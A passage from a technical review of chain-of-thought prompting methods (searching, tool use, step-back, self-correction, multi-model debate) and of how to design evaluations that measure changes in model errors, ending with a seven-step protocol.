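When most of a model's reasoning chains repeat the same mistake, correcting it takes new information or a different way of working. Several kinds of prompt try to provide these by having the model search for facts, run code, plan ahead or review its answer.

### Searching between steps

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had PaLM 540B alternate written thoughts with actions. They tested this method on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more Wikipedia pages. The model could search for a page and get its first five sentences, find the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer. Software carried out each action and added the result to the prompt before the model wrote its next thought. The searches should reduce false factual claims, since the model no longer has to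 rely on memory.

The accuracy scores, 27.4% for ReAct and 29.4% for CoT, don't show that they did. But Yao and colleagues read about 50 right and 50 wrong answers from each method and labelled them by hand. The table also converts the share of answers with each label into an approximate rate.

| Why the answer was wrong | CoT, share of errors | CoT, per 100 questions | ReAct, share of errors | ReAct, per 100 questions |
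|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated facts or reasoning | 56% | 40 | 0% | 0 |
| Reasoning error | 16% | 11 | 47% | 34 |
| Search found nothing useful | – | – | 23% | 17 |
| Right answer, but worded differently from the reference | 28% | 20 | 29% | 21 |

ReAct removed about 40 hallucinations per 100 questions but added about 23 reasoning errors and 17 failed searches, so the gains and losses almost exactly cancelled out. The reasoning errors include a fault specific to ReAct, in which the model repeats the same thoughts and actions in a loop. The model also had trouble recovering after a useless search.

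Because the samples are small, finding no hallucinations in about 50 ReAct failures is compatible with a true rate of up to 4 per 100 questions. Even so, the difference from CoT's 40 per 100 is far too large to be chance. Hallucinations also appeared in the reasoning behind 14% of CoT's correct answers and 6% of ReAct's.

Combining the two methods helps because they fail differently. One combination sampled 21 chains of thought and switched to ReAct if the most common answer got less than half the votes. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, it scored 64.6%, compared with 60.4% for voting alone and 60.9% for ReAct alone. On HotpotQA it gained less than a point over voting. Switching to ReAct lets the model look up new facts when the vote is split, whereas Bahuguna's rule could only add more votes.

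### Agents that act on a wrong thought

ReAct can also run an agent, a model that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) compared a ReAct agent with one that chose each action without writing anything first. Both agents played ALFWorld, a text game with 134 household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin.

| Success on ALFWorld | No reasoning | ReAct | ReflAct |
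|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 85.1% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.3% | 53.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7% | 81.3% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 29.1% | 60.5% |

GPT-4o completed 12 more tasks overall with ReAct than without reasoning, but Kim and colleagues found that ReAct also failed some tasks that the agent without reasoning had completed. In one failure, the agent had to find a bar of soap. It took a soap bottle from a cabinet, put it back, and then wrote that it should look in the same cabinet again. In another, it had seen some lead on a table and planned its next move as if it were already carrying the lead.

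A written thought strongly influences the next action. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average entropy of the probabilities over possible actions fell from 1.23 without thoughts to 0.30 with them. The agent becomes more decisive whether the thought is right or wrong, much as CoT makes a model more confident in a wrong answer.

With ReflAct, the agent describes its current state in relation to the goal instead of planning its next action. For example, it might write that it is at cabinet 2, holding nothing, and still needs a spray bottle. Kim and colleagues report that ReflAct was never the only method to fail a task, and conclude that it introduces no new failures. That doesn't quite follow, because ReAct and ReflAct may both fail a task that the agent without reasoning completes.

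The size of the gain is also uncertain. *SGG-ReflAct* (Jung and Jung, 2026) reran ReflAct with Llama 3.1 8B, which completed only 35.8% of the tasks, compared with 60.5% in the original paper. When the model first wrote a plan of four sub-goals and then reflected on the current one at each step, success rose to 50.7% and invalid actions fell from 43.3% to 29.9%. The plan had to name the operations required. A poor plan could make the agent perform worse than having no plan. In Kim's experiments, writing a plan at the start and following it without further reasoning barely helped the same model on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. The model succeeded on 14.7% of them with the plan, compared with 14.2% with no reasoning and 27.5% with ReAct.

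Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, question whether ReAct's gains come from alternating thoughts and actions. When they moved all the thoughts in the worked examples to the beginning, GPT-4's success on ALFWorld rose from 23.3% to 43.3%, and both GPT-3.5 models improved by similar amounts, while Claude Opus fell from 56.6% to 50.0%. When they replaced the thoughts with text unrelated to the task, GPT-4 still improved on its original score, reaching 36.6%, but Claude Opus fell to 30.0%. They conclude that the content of the thoughts matters little, though Claude is an exception, and that success depends mainly on how closely the examples resemble the new task.

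### Handing the calculation to a program

In program-aided prompting, the model writes code and an interpreter runs it. This eliminates calculation slips, but the interpreter cannot check whether the code describes the right problem. For example, a program that multiplies 4 feet by 6 inches prints 24 for the problem about Tracy's wire, the same wrong answer that PaLM 62B reached in words.

The gain therefore depends on how many errors were slips, and very few of PaLM 540B's errors on GSM8K were. A program can do more than a calculator, though, because it also stores intermediate values.

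Tool use adds the risk that the model's code will fail. In *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2026) had models check claims against tables using either CoT or CodeAct, in which the model writes Python, sees the output and continues. On Wikipedia tables, Qwen3-32B scored 84.5% with CoT and 85.9% with CodeAct. On SciTab, whose tables come from scientific papers, it scored 66.4% with CoT and 58.0% with CodeAct. Qwen3 models can run with their reasoning mode on or off. It was probably off here, since direct answers scored only 64.1% on the Wikipedia tables.

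In a sample of 20 of CodeAct's wrong answers on SciTab, some had more than one cause. Six involved faulty code, and in four of those the program did not run, mostly because of syntax errors. Three involved faulty reasoning, such as misreading the claim, and 14 involved problems in the data itself, including vague claims and wrong reference labels. With an error rate of 42%, six in 20 comes to roughly 13 code failures per 100 claims, though a sample this small allows only a rough estimate. Using code also added its own kind of error, since the model often copied numbers from the table into its programs and sometimes got them wrong.

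Du and colleagues also compared CoT, claim by claim on 50 SciTab claims, with a version of ReAct that queries the table in SQL, a database language. They first tuned the instructions for both methods.

| | Only ReAct right | Only CoT right | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 6 | 2 | 33 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 5 | 22 | 15 |

With the larger model, only ReAct was right in six cases, and in four of them CoT had misread the direction of a measure, for instance by treating a lower error rate as a worse result. With the smaller model, only CoT was right in five cases, and in all five ReAct's query had failed to run. ReAct did better than CoT in the sample with the larger model, but on all 429 test claims CoT scored 68.8% and ReAct 61.5%.

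Querying less often can reduce errors. Before its instructions were tuned, Qwen3-32B queried the table for 90% of the claims, and only 42% of the queries ran successfully. A different set of tuned instructions, which discouraged unnecessary queries, reduced the share of claims it queried to 35% and raised ReAct's accuracy from 61.5% to 66.2%.

### Asking a broader question first

Step-Back prompting is meant to prevent errors that arise when a model goes straight to the details. *Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a question about which school Estella Leopold attended between August and November 1954. The model first asks for her education history and then uses the answer to find the school. For a physics problem, it first states the relevant principle, such as the ideal gas law.

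On TimeQA, a set of questions tied to particular dates, PaLM 2 scored 41.5% without the method. It reached 68.7% with Step-Back and retrieval, which means that software fetched relevant passages and added them to the prompt. According to the paper, this fixed 39.9% of the wrong predictions while causing 5.6% errors. These percentages don't fit the gain of 27.2 points:

- If both are percentages of all questions, the gain should be 39.9 − 5.6 = 34.3 points.
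- If they are percentages of the wrong and right answers respectively, the gain should be 0.399 × 58.5 − 0.056 × 41.5 = 21.0 points.

The method fixed at least seven times as many answers as it broke on either reading, but the exact numbers remain unknown.

On the physics test, Step-Back "corrects 20.5% errors" and introduces 11.9%. These percentages match 31 and 18 of the test's 151 questions, so they are shares of all the questions, not of the errors. Step-Back therefore fixed about 60% of the roughly 51 wrong answers and got wrong 18% of the roughly 100 questions that had been answered correctly. An exact McNemar test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the difference in this single comparison could be due to chance, although average accuracy over five runs also rose, from 66.4% to 73.2%.

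Of the physics errors that remained with Step-Back prompting, fewer than 10% came from a wrong or incomplete principle. Most came from faulty reasoning or mathematics after the model had found the right principle. On TimeQA, more than half of the remaining errors were reasoning errors, and 45% occurred because the search missed the relevant passage. On GSM8K, where the principles are just addition and multiplication, Step-Back scored 84.3% and CoT 84.4%. Plan-and-Solve prompts were similarly limited, since they reduced missing steps but not misreadings.

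### Asking a model to check its answer

In the usual procedure for self-correction, the model answers, reviews its answer for problems, and then answers again with the review in the prompt. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ran up to two rounds of this without telling the model whether its answer was right.

| Accuracy: first answer → one round → two rounds | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
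|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 75.1 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 38.1 → 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 91.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 79.5 → 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 → 88.0 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 81.5 → 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 → 43.5 → 36.5 | 64.0 → 37.5 → 36.5 |

No model's final score was higher than its first. The tests of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 used only 200 questions each, so chance could explain a fall of two or three points, but not Llama 2's much larger fall.

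GPT-3.5 changed about a quarter of its answers on GSM8K, or some 330 out of 1,319, but ended up with only about 16 fewer right. On CommonsenseQA, where wrong options often look relevant, the request for a review seems to have made the model more likely to choose a different option. The wording of the request also affects accuracy. After one round of review, Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K was 43.5% when the prompt asked it to report any serious problems, and 58.0% when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct.

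Some reported gains from self-correction come from a poor first prompt. On a constrained writing task, an earlier team raised a model's score from 44.0% to 67.0% by having it revise its work, but the feedback prompt stated requirements that the first prompt had left vague. When Huang and colleagues put those requirements in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before any revision, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

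### Looking for the faulty step

A model might do better if it looked for the exact place where its reasoning went wrong. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 chains of thought from PaLM 2 and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. They then asked other models to find it by reading the whole chain and naming the step, by giving a yes-or-no verdict on each step, or by writing out their reasoning about each step before giving the verdict.

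The table shows GPT-4's results for these three levels of checking, from coarse to fine. It omits a fifth task that had only six sound chains.

| Task | Sound chains wrongly accused | Faulty chains with the mistake correctly located |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 12% → 18% → 41% | 28% → 39% → 31% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 18% → 18% → 20% | 59% → 63% → 92% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 47% → 53% → 73% | 42% → 42% → 45% |
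| Closing brackets in order | 2% → 21% → 86% | 7% → 41% → 44% |

Finer checking led to more sound chains being rejected on every task. On object tracking, the increase was worth accepting because finer checking found nearly all the mistakes. In arithmetic, reasoning about each step located only slightly more mistakes than reading the whole chain did, and it led GPT-4 to reject almost three quarters of the sound chains. Some of these rates come from only about 30 chains, but the direction is consistent.

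Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag about 40% of sound ten-step chains.

Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, found an extreme case of self-criticism making answers worse. They gave GPT-4 100 networks of points and asked it to colour each point so that no two connected points matched. It got 16 right on the first try, but only one right with up to 15 rounds of self-criticism. GPT-4 had produced a correct colouring at some stage in 40 of the 100 cases, but it never accepted one when checking its answers, usually because it wrongly claimed that two points were connected. In a separate test, it accepted only 2 of 100 correct colourings.

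### Debate between copies of a model

In a debate, several copies of a language model each answer the same question, then read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. The group's answer is usually the most common one at the end. Debate is meant to let a copy with a good argument correct the others.

Recent counts suggest that debate can persuade models to abandon right answers as well as wrong ones. On MMLU questions, *HCP-MAD* (2026) found that standard debate changed 6.1% of all answers from wrong to right and 14.9% from right to wrong, while self-consistency fixed 3.9% and broke 1.8%. The paper proposes its own form of debate, which fixed 6.4% and broke 1.1%, so there was little incentive to optimize the standard version. But *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) also found more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right, both in the first round and in later ones.

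*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) examined judgements about whether a source supports a text. When a debating panel and a single model gave different labels, the panel was right in 54% of cases on one dataset, 50% on another and 30% on a third. The single model was not the one used in the panel, so these figures mix the effect of debate with the difference between models. Comparing the panel with another single model reversed some of the results.

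*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) found that debating models switched options in only 4% to 5% of turns, mainly when they conceded to a peer that had objected. Because switches are so rare, debate favours whichever answer starts with the most support. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that models that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time, but that groups rarely overturned a wrong majority. A debate therefore gives much the same result as a vote but takes more computation. On GSM8K, with nine responses for each method, Huang and colleagues found that voting scored 88.2% and debate 83.0%.

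Debate also removes a useful warning sign. A split vote suggests that a question is hard, but groups that debate almost always end up unanimous, whether or not they are right. According to *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), between 70% and 90% of debating groups stopped changing their answers after a single turn, and at least 94% were unanimous by turn 12.

### When outside feedback changes the result

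Self-correction works much better if something other than the model decides when to stop. When Huang and colleagues used the answer key to end the process as soon as an answer was right, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA. Using the key this way prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, but it also makes guessing effective. GPT-3.5 fixed 57% of its errors on CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options, but a model that picked an untried option at random each time it was told to try again would fix half of them within two rounds.

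Stechly and colleagues saw the same thing with the coloured networks. When a reliable program checked each attempt, GPT-4's score rose from 16% to about 40%. It made no significant difference whether the program listed every mistake or only reported that the colouring was wrong. Sampling 15 separate answers and letting the program pick a correct one also gave 40%. The improvement came from more attempts and a checker that could identify a correct answer.

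An answer key isn't available in real use, but some tasks provide their own signal of success. Code can be run against tests, and a household agent can see whether its task is complete. *Reflexion* (2023) uses this kind of signal on ALFWorld. After a failed attempt, the agent writes down what went wrong and tries again with those notes in its prompt. Over 12 consecutive trials, it completed 130 of the 134 tasks. An agent that retried without notes stopped improving after six or seven trials, so the content of the feedback did matter here.

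In Tyen's experiments, PaLM 2 was told which step contained the first mistake and redid the chain from there. In word sorting, this fixed 60 of 255 wrong answers. It also broke 5 of 45 right ones, which were redone because a chain with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. Redoing the chain from a random step fixed only 30 and broke 7. Even when the mistake is correctly located, these rates imply that the method would raise word-sorting accuracy only for a model that starts below about 68%, and would lower it for one that starts higher.

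## Designing a comparison that shows the change in errors

Details of the experimental setup can hide a change in a model's errors or make one appear where there is none. More than half of Kojima's coin-flip gain disappeared when the closing phrase of the prompt changed, and some of MedGemma's apparent loss with CoT may come from a 256-token limit. What the evaluator accepts as a direct answer is one of the most important of these details.

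### Requested and forced baselines

Most researchers get a direct answer by asking the model for one. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, call this the requested baseline. Of the 20 published comparisons they examined, only four constrained the direct answer, so in the other 16 the model was free to reason first. Their alternative is the forced baseline, in which the evaluator writes the opening of the answer into the model's reply and lets the model add at most 16 tokens, which leaves no room for reasoning.

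Models often reason even when told not to. Across 29 open-weight models, an average of 43% of answers requested this way on GSM8K ran past 16 tokens, with individual models ranging from 0% to 100%. When the prompt forbade any working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were still that long. Not all of the extra text was reasoning, since a language model that judged a sample of the long answers found a step towards the solution in 63% of those on GSM8K and 68% of those on MATH-500.

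Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, shows how much this can matter. With its reasoning mode off, it gave long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 problems when asked for the answer alone. CoT improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over the requested baseline and by 16.0 points over the forced one. If long requested answers are as accurate as CoT answers, and short ones as accurate as forced answers, then:

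gain over requested baseline ≈ (1 − share of long answers) × gain over forced baseline

For Qwen4-Max this gives 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, so reasoning in the baseline explains most of the difference. The formula did not work on HotpotQA, where a long answer is often just a long name.

The baseline also affects which models seem to benefit from CoT, because some models reason much more than others even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. Switching baselines changed which model gained more in about one in five pairs of models. Changing the prompt's wording and layout with the same baseline did so in only 4% to 8% of pairs.

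The choice of baseline can even reverse an effect. Putting five example questions with answers but no reasoning before the real question lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.7 points in the requested baseline and raised it by 2.9 points in the forced one. The examples nearly stopped the models from reasoning unasked, cutting the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0%. A few-shot direct baseline, like the one Wei and colleagues used, is therefore probably closer to a true direct answer than a zero-shot request.

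Reasoning in the baseline also hides changes in the kinds of error models make. If most of the "direct" answers contain reasoning, the experiment mainly compares one set of chains of thought with another, and both can contain the same misreadings and missing steps. Ariel and colleagues also found that models were more likely to write long answers to harder questions, which are the ones CoT is most likely to fix. A baseline that only asks for direct answers therefore probably hides more of the answers CoT fixes than of those it breaks.

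How reliably models follow an instruction not to reason depends on the type of question. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) told six models, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, to answer without reasoning. A visible inference still appeared in 62% of responses to open-ended questions, compared with 5.4% for multiple-choice and 0.1% for yes-or-no questions.

Forcing an answer by writing the start of the model's reply also has side effects. One of Ariel's models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rarely wrote any working when asked for only the answer, yet it scored 36.2% on MATH-500 with that request and 50.7% when the evaluators wrote the start of its reply. The evaluator also has to cut the reply short. When Lei and colleagues wrote the start but let the model continue, some models reasoned inside the space for the answer, or answered, explained and then changed their answer.

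A team that will deploy a model with a prompt requesting a short answer should use that prompt as its baseline. A baseline that forces the model to answer without writing out its reasoning comes closer to isolating the effect of written reasoning.

With some flagship models, an evaluator can neither turn reasoning off nor force an answer by beginning the model's reply. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 reject any request that turns reasoning off, while Sonnet 5 still accepts such requests. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* adds that Fable 5.1 rejects requests in which the user has begun the model's reply. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* warns that the lowest reasoning setting does not guarantee that reasoning is off, and Gemini 3.1 Pro does not offer that setting. The Claude models can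 skip reasoning on simple requests, but an evaluator who kept only those answers would mostly be left with easy questions.

### Asking each question many times

Suppose a model gets a question right half the time with either prompt. If the evaluator runs each prompt once, the question will appear fixed a quarter of the time and broken another quarter, even though changing the prompt made no difference. To separate real changes from luck, the evaluator has to ask each question repeatedly with both prompts.

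For the Wharton report *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 25 times with each prompt. CoT raised average accuracy for all five non-reasoning models, with gains from 4.4 points for GPT-4o mini (not statistically significant) to 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

When a question counted as correct only if the model got it right in all 25 trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10.1 points and GPT-4o did not change significantly. The other three models got worse, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the largest average gain. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 17.2 points, or a net 34 questions. Meincke and colleagues conclude that CoT helps with difficult questions but makes answers more variable, which causes occasional errors on easy ones. They used a requested baseline, though this probably matters less for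 multiple-choice questions.

An invented test with five easy and five hard questions, each asked 25 times, shows how the measures can disagree:

| | Direct answer | CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to each easy question | 25 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Right answers to each hard question | 5 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 78% |
| Questions right in every trial | 50% | 0% |
| Questions right in at least 90% of trials | 50% | 50% |
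| Questions right in most trials | 50% | 100% |

Average accuracy suits a product that shows each user one answer, and the majority measure suits one that takes a vote. The strictest measure suits uses where even rare errors are unacceptable, but its result depends heavily on the number of trials. If a model answers a question correctly 98% of the time, it has a 90% chance of being right in every one of 5 trials, 60% for 25 trials and 13% for 100.

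With repeated trials, a question can count as partly fixed or partly broken. Accuracy on each hard question in the table rises from 20% to 60%, which adds 0.4 to the fixed total, and each easy question adds 0.04 to the broken total. The totals are 2.0 fixed and 0.2 broken. The difference of 1.8 questions out of ten equals the 18-point rise in average accuracy. Chance still inflates both totals, as it does with single runs.

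Repeated sampling makes the average more precise, but only up to a point. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. With N questions and K samples of each, the variance of the measured difference between two methods is:

(data variance + prediction variance / K) / N

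Adding questions reduces both the noise from the choice of questions and the prediction noise, which is the variation between a model's answers to the same question. Sampling more answers per question reduces only the prediction noise. In Wang's example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models has to reach about 11 points to be significant if an evaluator treats their scores as independent. Comparing the models question by question lowers that threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many samples per question lowers it to between 2 and 4. The reduction may be smaller when comparing CoT with direct answers, because the effect of CoT differs so much from one question to another.

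### Outputs without a readable answer

Outputs that reach the token limit or that a script cannot read look like reasoning errors, so a method that produces more such outputs seems to cause more reasoning errors.

Ariel's team scored every output twice. Strict scoring accepted a correct answer only if it was in a box, as the prompt required, while content scoring also accepted correct answers in other forms. When prompted for a direct answer to a GSM8K problem, Qwen3.5-122B usually left out the box. It scored 11.4% with strict scoring and 40.2% with content scoring, while its CoT score was about 97% either way. Strict scoring therefore inflated the CoT gain from 56.8 points to 85.4.

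Strict scoring can also understate the gain. On BIG-Bench Hard, the 28 open-weight models tested had a median gain of 11.8 points with strict scoring and 20.5 with content scoring. Human raters checked a sample of the outputs that only content scoring had accepted and agreed that 98.1% had the right answer.

Reasoning modes also affect format errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that Qwen3 models were especially prone to format errors with reasoning off, and that these errors were negligible with reasoning on. Counting them as reasoning errors would overstate how many reasoning errors the mode prevents.

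A token limit that is high enough for one method may be too low for another. With their trained reasoning mode on, eight of Ariel's models averaged 85.5% on MATH-500 when they could write up to 30,720 tokens. Their average dropped to 51.7% when the researchers cut the outputs at 3,072 tokens, the limit used for CoT. *Teaching LLMs String Matching, Backtracking, and Error Recovery* (2026) attributes 30 of a puzzle-solving model's 62 failures to outputs that reached the limit before giving an answer.

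Publishing the rates of truncated and unreadable outputs lets readers judge how much these failures matter. *GTA* (2026), which tests models on graph problems, concludes that they cannot explain its results. That is convincing for the easy problems, where the failures came to 1.0% and the gap between two versions of the system was 7.0 points. It is less convincing for the hard problems, where the failures came to 3.3%, nearly as large as the 3.8-point gap.

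Failures such as truncated outputs matter even at low rates when a test requires repeated success. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found that only 5% of 5,823 failed attempts by current models were refusals, truncated outputs or technical errors. But one of its measures requires 16 successes in a row on a family of related questions. Claude Haiku 5.5, which can reason at great length before answering, reached the output limit in 2.0% of its attempts, and those attempts affected 14.7% of the families.

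### Labelling the errors

Researchers often give each wrong answer a single label but choose it in different ways. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) used a model to pick the most critical mistake, while *MathDebugger* (2025) had annotators mark the earliest mistake that made an answer invalid.

When answers contain more than one error, giving each answer a single label can make a fall in one kind of error look like a rise in another. For example, among 100 wrong answers, 40 might contain only a misreading, 20 only a calculation slip, and 40 a misreading followed by a slip. Labelling each answer by its earliest error gives 80 misreadings and 20 slips. If a new prompt prevents every misreading but has no effect on slips, 40 answers become right and the other 60 are labelled as slips. The number of answers labelled as slips triples, although 60 answers contained a slip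 both before and after the change.

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) covers 1,546 wrong answers to maths problems in eleven languages, from twelve models, some with reasoning training. In half of these answers, a labelling model found evidence of more than one kind of fault. A classifier then tested for each kind in turn and kept the first match. When only the order of the tests changed, the share of failures attributed to noticing a necessary detail and then dropping or misusing it went from 26.4% to 76.4%.

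The labels can also be unreliable. Researchers often measure agreement between labellers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Beesetty's labelling model and native speakers of the languages almost always agreed on whether an answer was right (kappa 0.932). They agreed about the dropped detail in only 50.7% of 142 wrong answers, close to the 45.7% expected by chance (kappa 0.093).

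The problem came mostly from the labelling model's instructions. Two groups of native speakers agreed with each other fairly well, at 0.659. When Beesetty gave the labelling model the same instructions as the people, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636. Both figures leave out unclear cases. Everyone also saw the same example of the fault, which may account for some of the agreement.

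Some of the original disagreement came from errors in the test. In two problems, the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the fact that one owner's puppies had spots. The answer key gave 89%, but the translated text supported an answer of 11%. The labelling model attributed 27 of the 32 wrong answers to these versions to a dropped detail, while the two groups of native speakers attributed only 4 and 8 to that cause.

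Giving each kind of fault its own yes-or-no label avoids the problem of order. In *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025), two authors labelled errors this way and reached an average kappa of 0.88, though they presumably knew the categories better than outside labellers would. Park and colleagues found that vision-language models detected contradictions and invented details well but often failed to notice a missing step, so a count that relies on a model may understate missing steps.

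Published confidence intervals rarely account for such problems. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications because they ignored factors such as the choice of judging model and the wording of its prompt. The correct intervals would be two to three times as wide.

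A direct answer has no steps to label, so an evaluator can compare misreadings between two kinds of CoT prompt, but not between CoT and direct answering. To compare CoT with direct answering, the evaluator has to use errors that are visible in the final answer, such as broken instructions, biased choices and false alarms.

A partial solution for arithmetic is to choose problems in which different mistakes lead to different wrong answers. In the problem about Tracy's wire, an answer of 24 suggests that the model multiplied feet by inches, even if it doesn't show its working. This doesn't help when two mistakes lead to the same number, as with Henry's 40.

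### A protocol

1. Give every method the same questions, and set the answer format and token limits in advance. Check the answer key wherever every method fails.
2. Sample each question repeatedly with each method, ideally 25 times or so, using the temperature planned for deployment. Collect a second batch with the old prompt to measure how much changes by chance.
3. Measure both the requested and the forced baseline where the model allows it, and report how many requested answers ran past the forced limit. In Ariel's mathematics tests, 50 questions were enough to estimate this share.
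4. Report refusals, truncated outputs and unreadable answers separately for each method. Read a sample by hand before counting any of them as reasoning errors.
5. Count fixed and broken answers, then give the rate of each kind of error per 100 questions, using yes-or-no labels and at least two labellers. Leave the comparison with direct answers blank for any kind that only a written chain can reveal.
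6. Put an interval around every difference. McNemar's test works for single runs. For repeated samples, draw whole questions at random with replacement, keep all the samples of each question together, recalculate the difference, and repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for the same reason, because answers to versions of one question are not independent.
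7. Report the results at the threshold that the application will use. For a filter, that means recall at the false positive rate the operator can accept. For a task that the model must get right every time, it means the share of questions with no failures, along with the number of trials.
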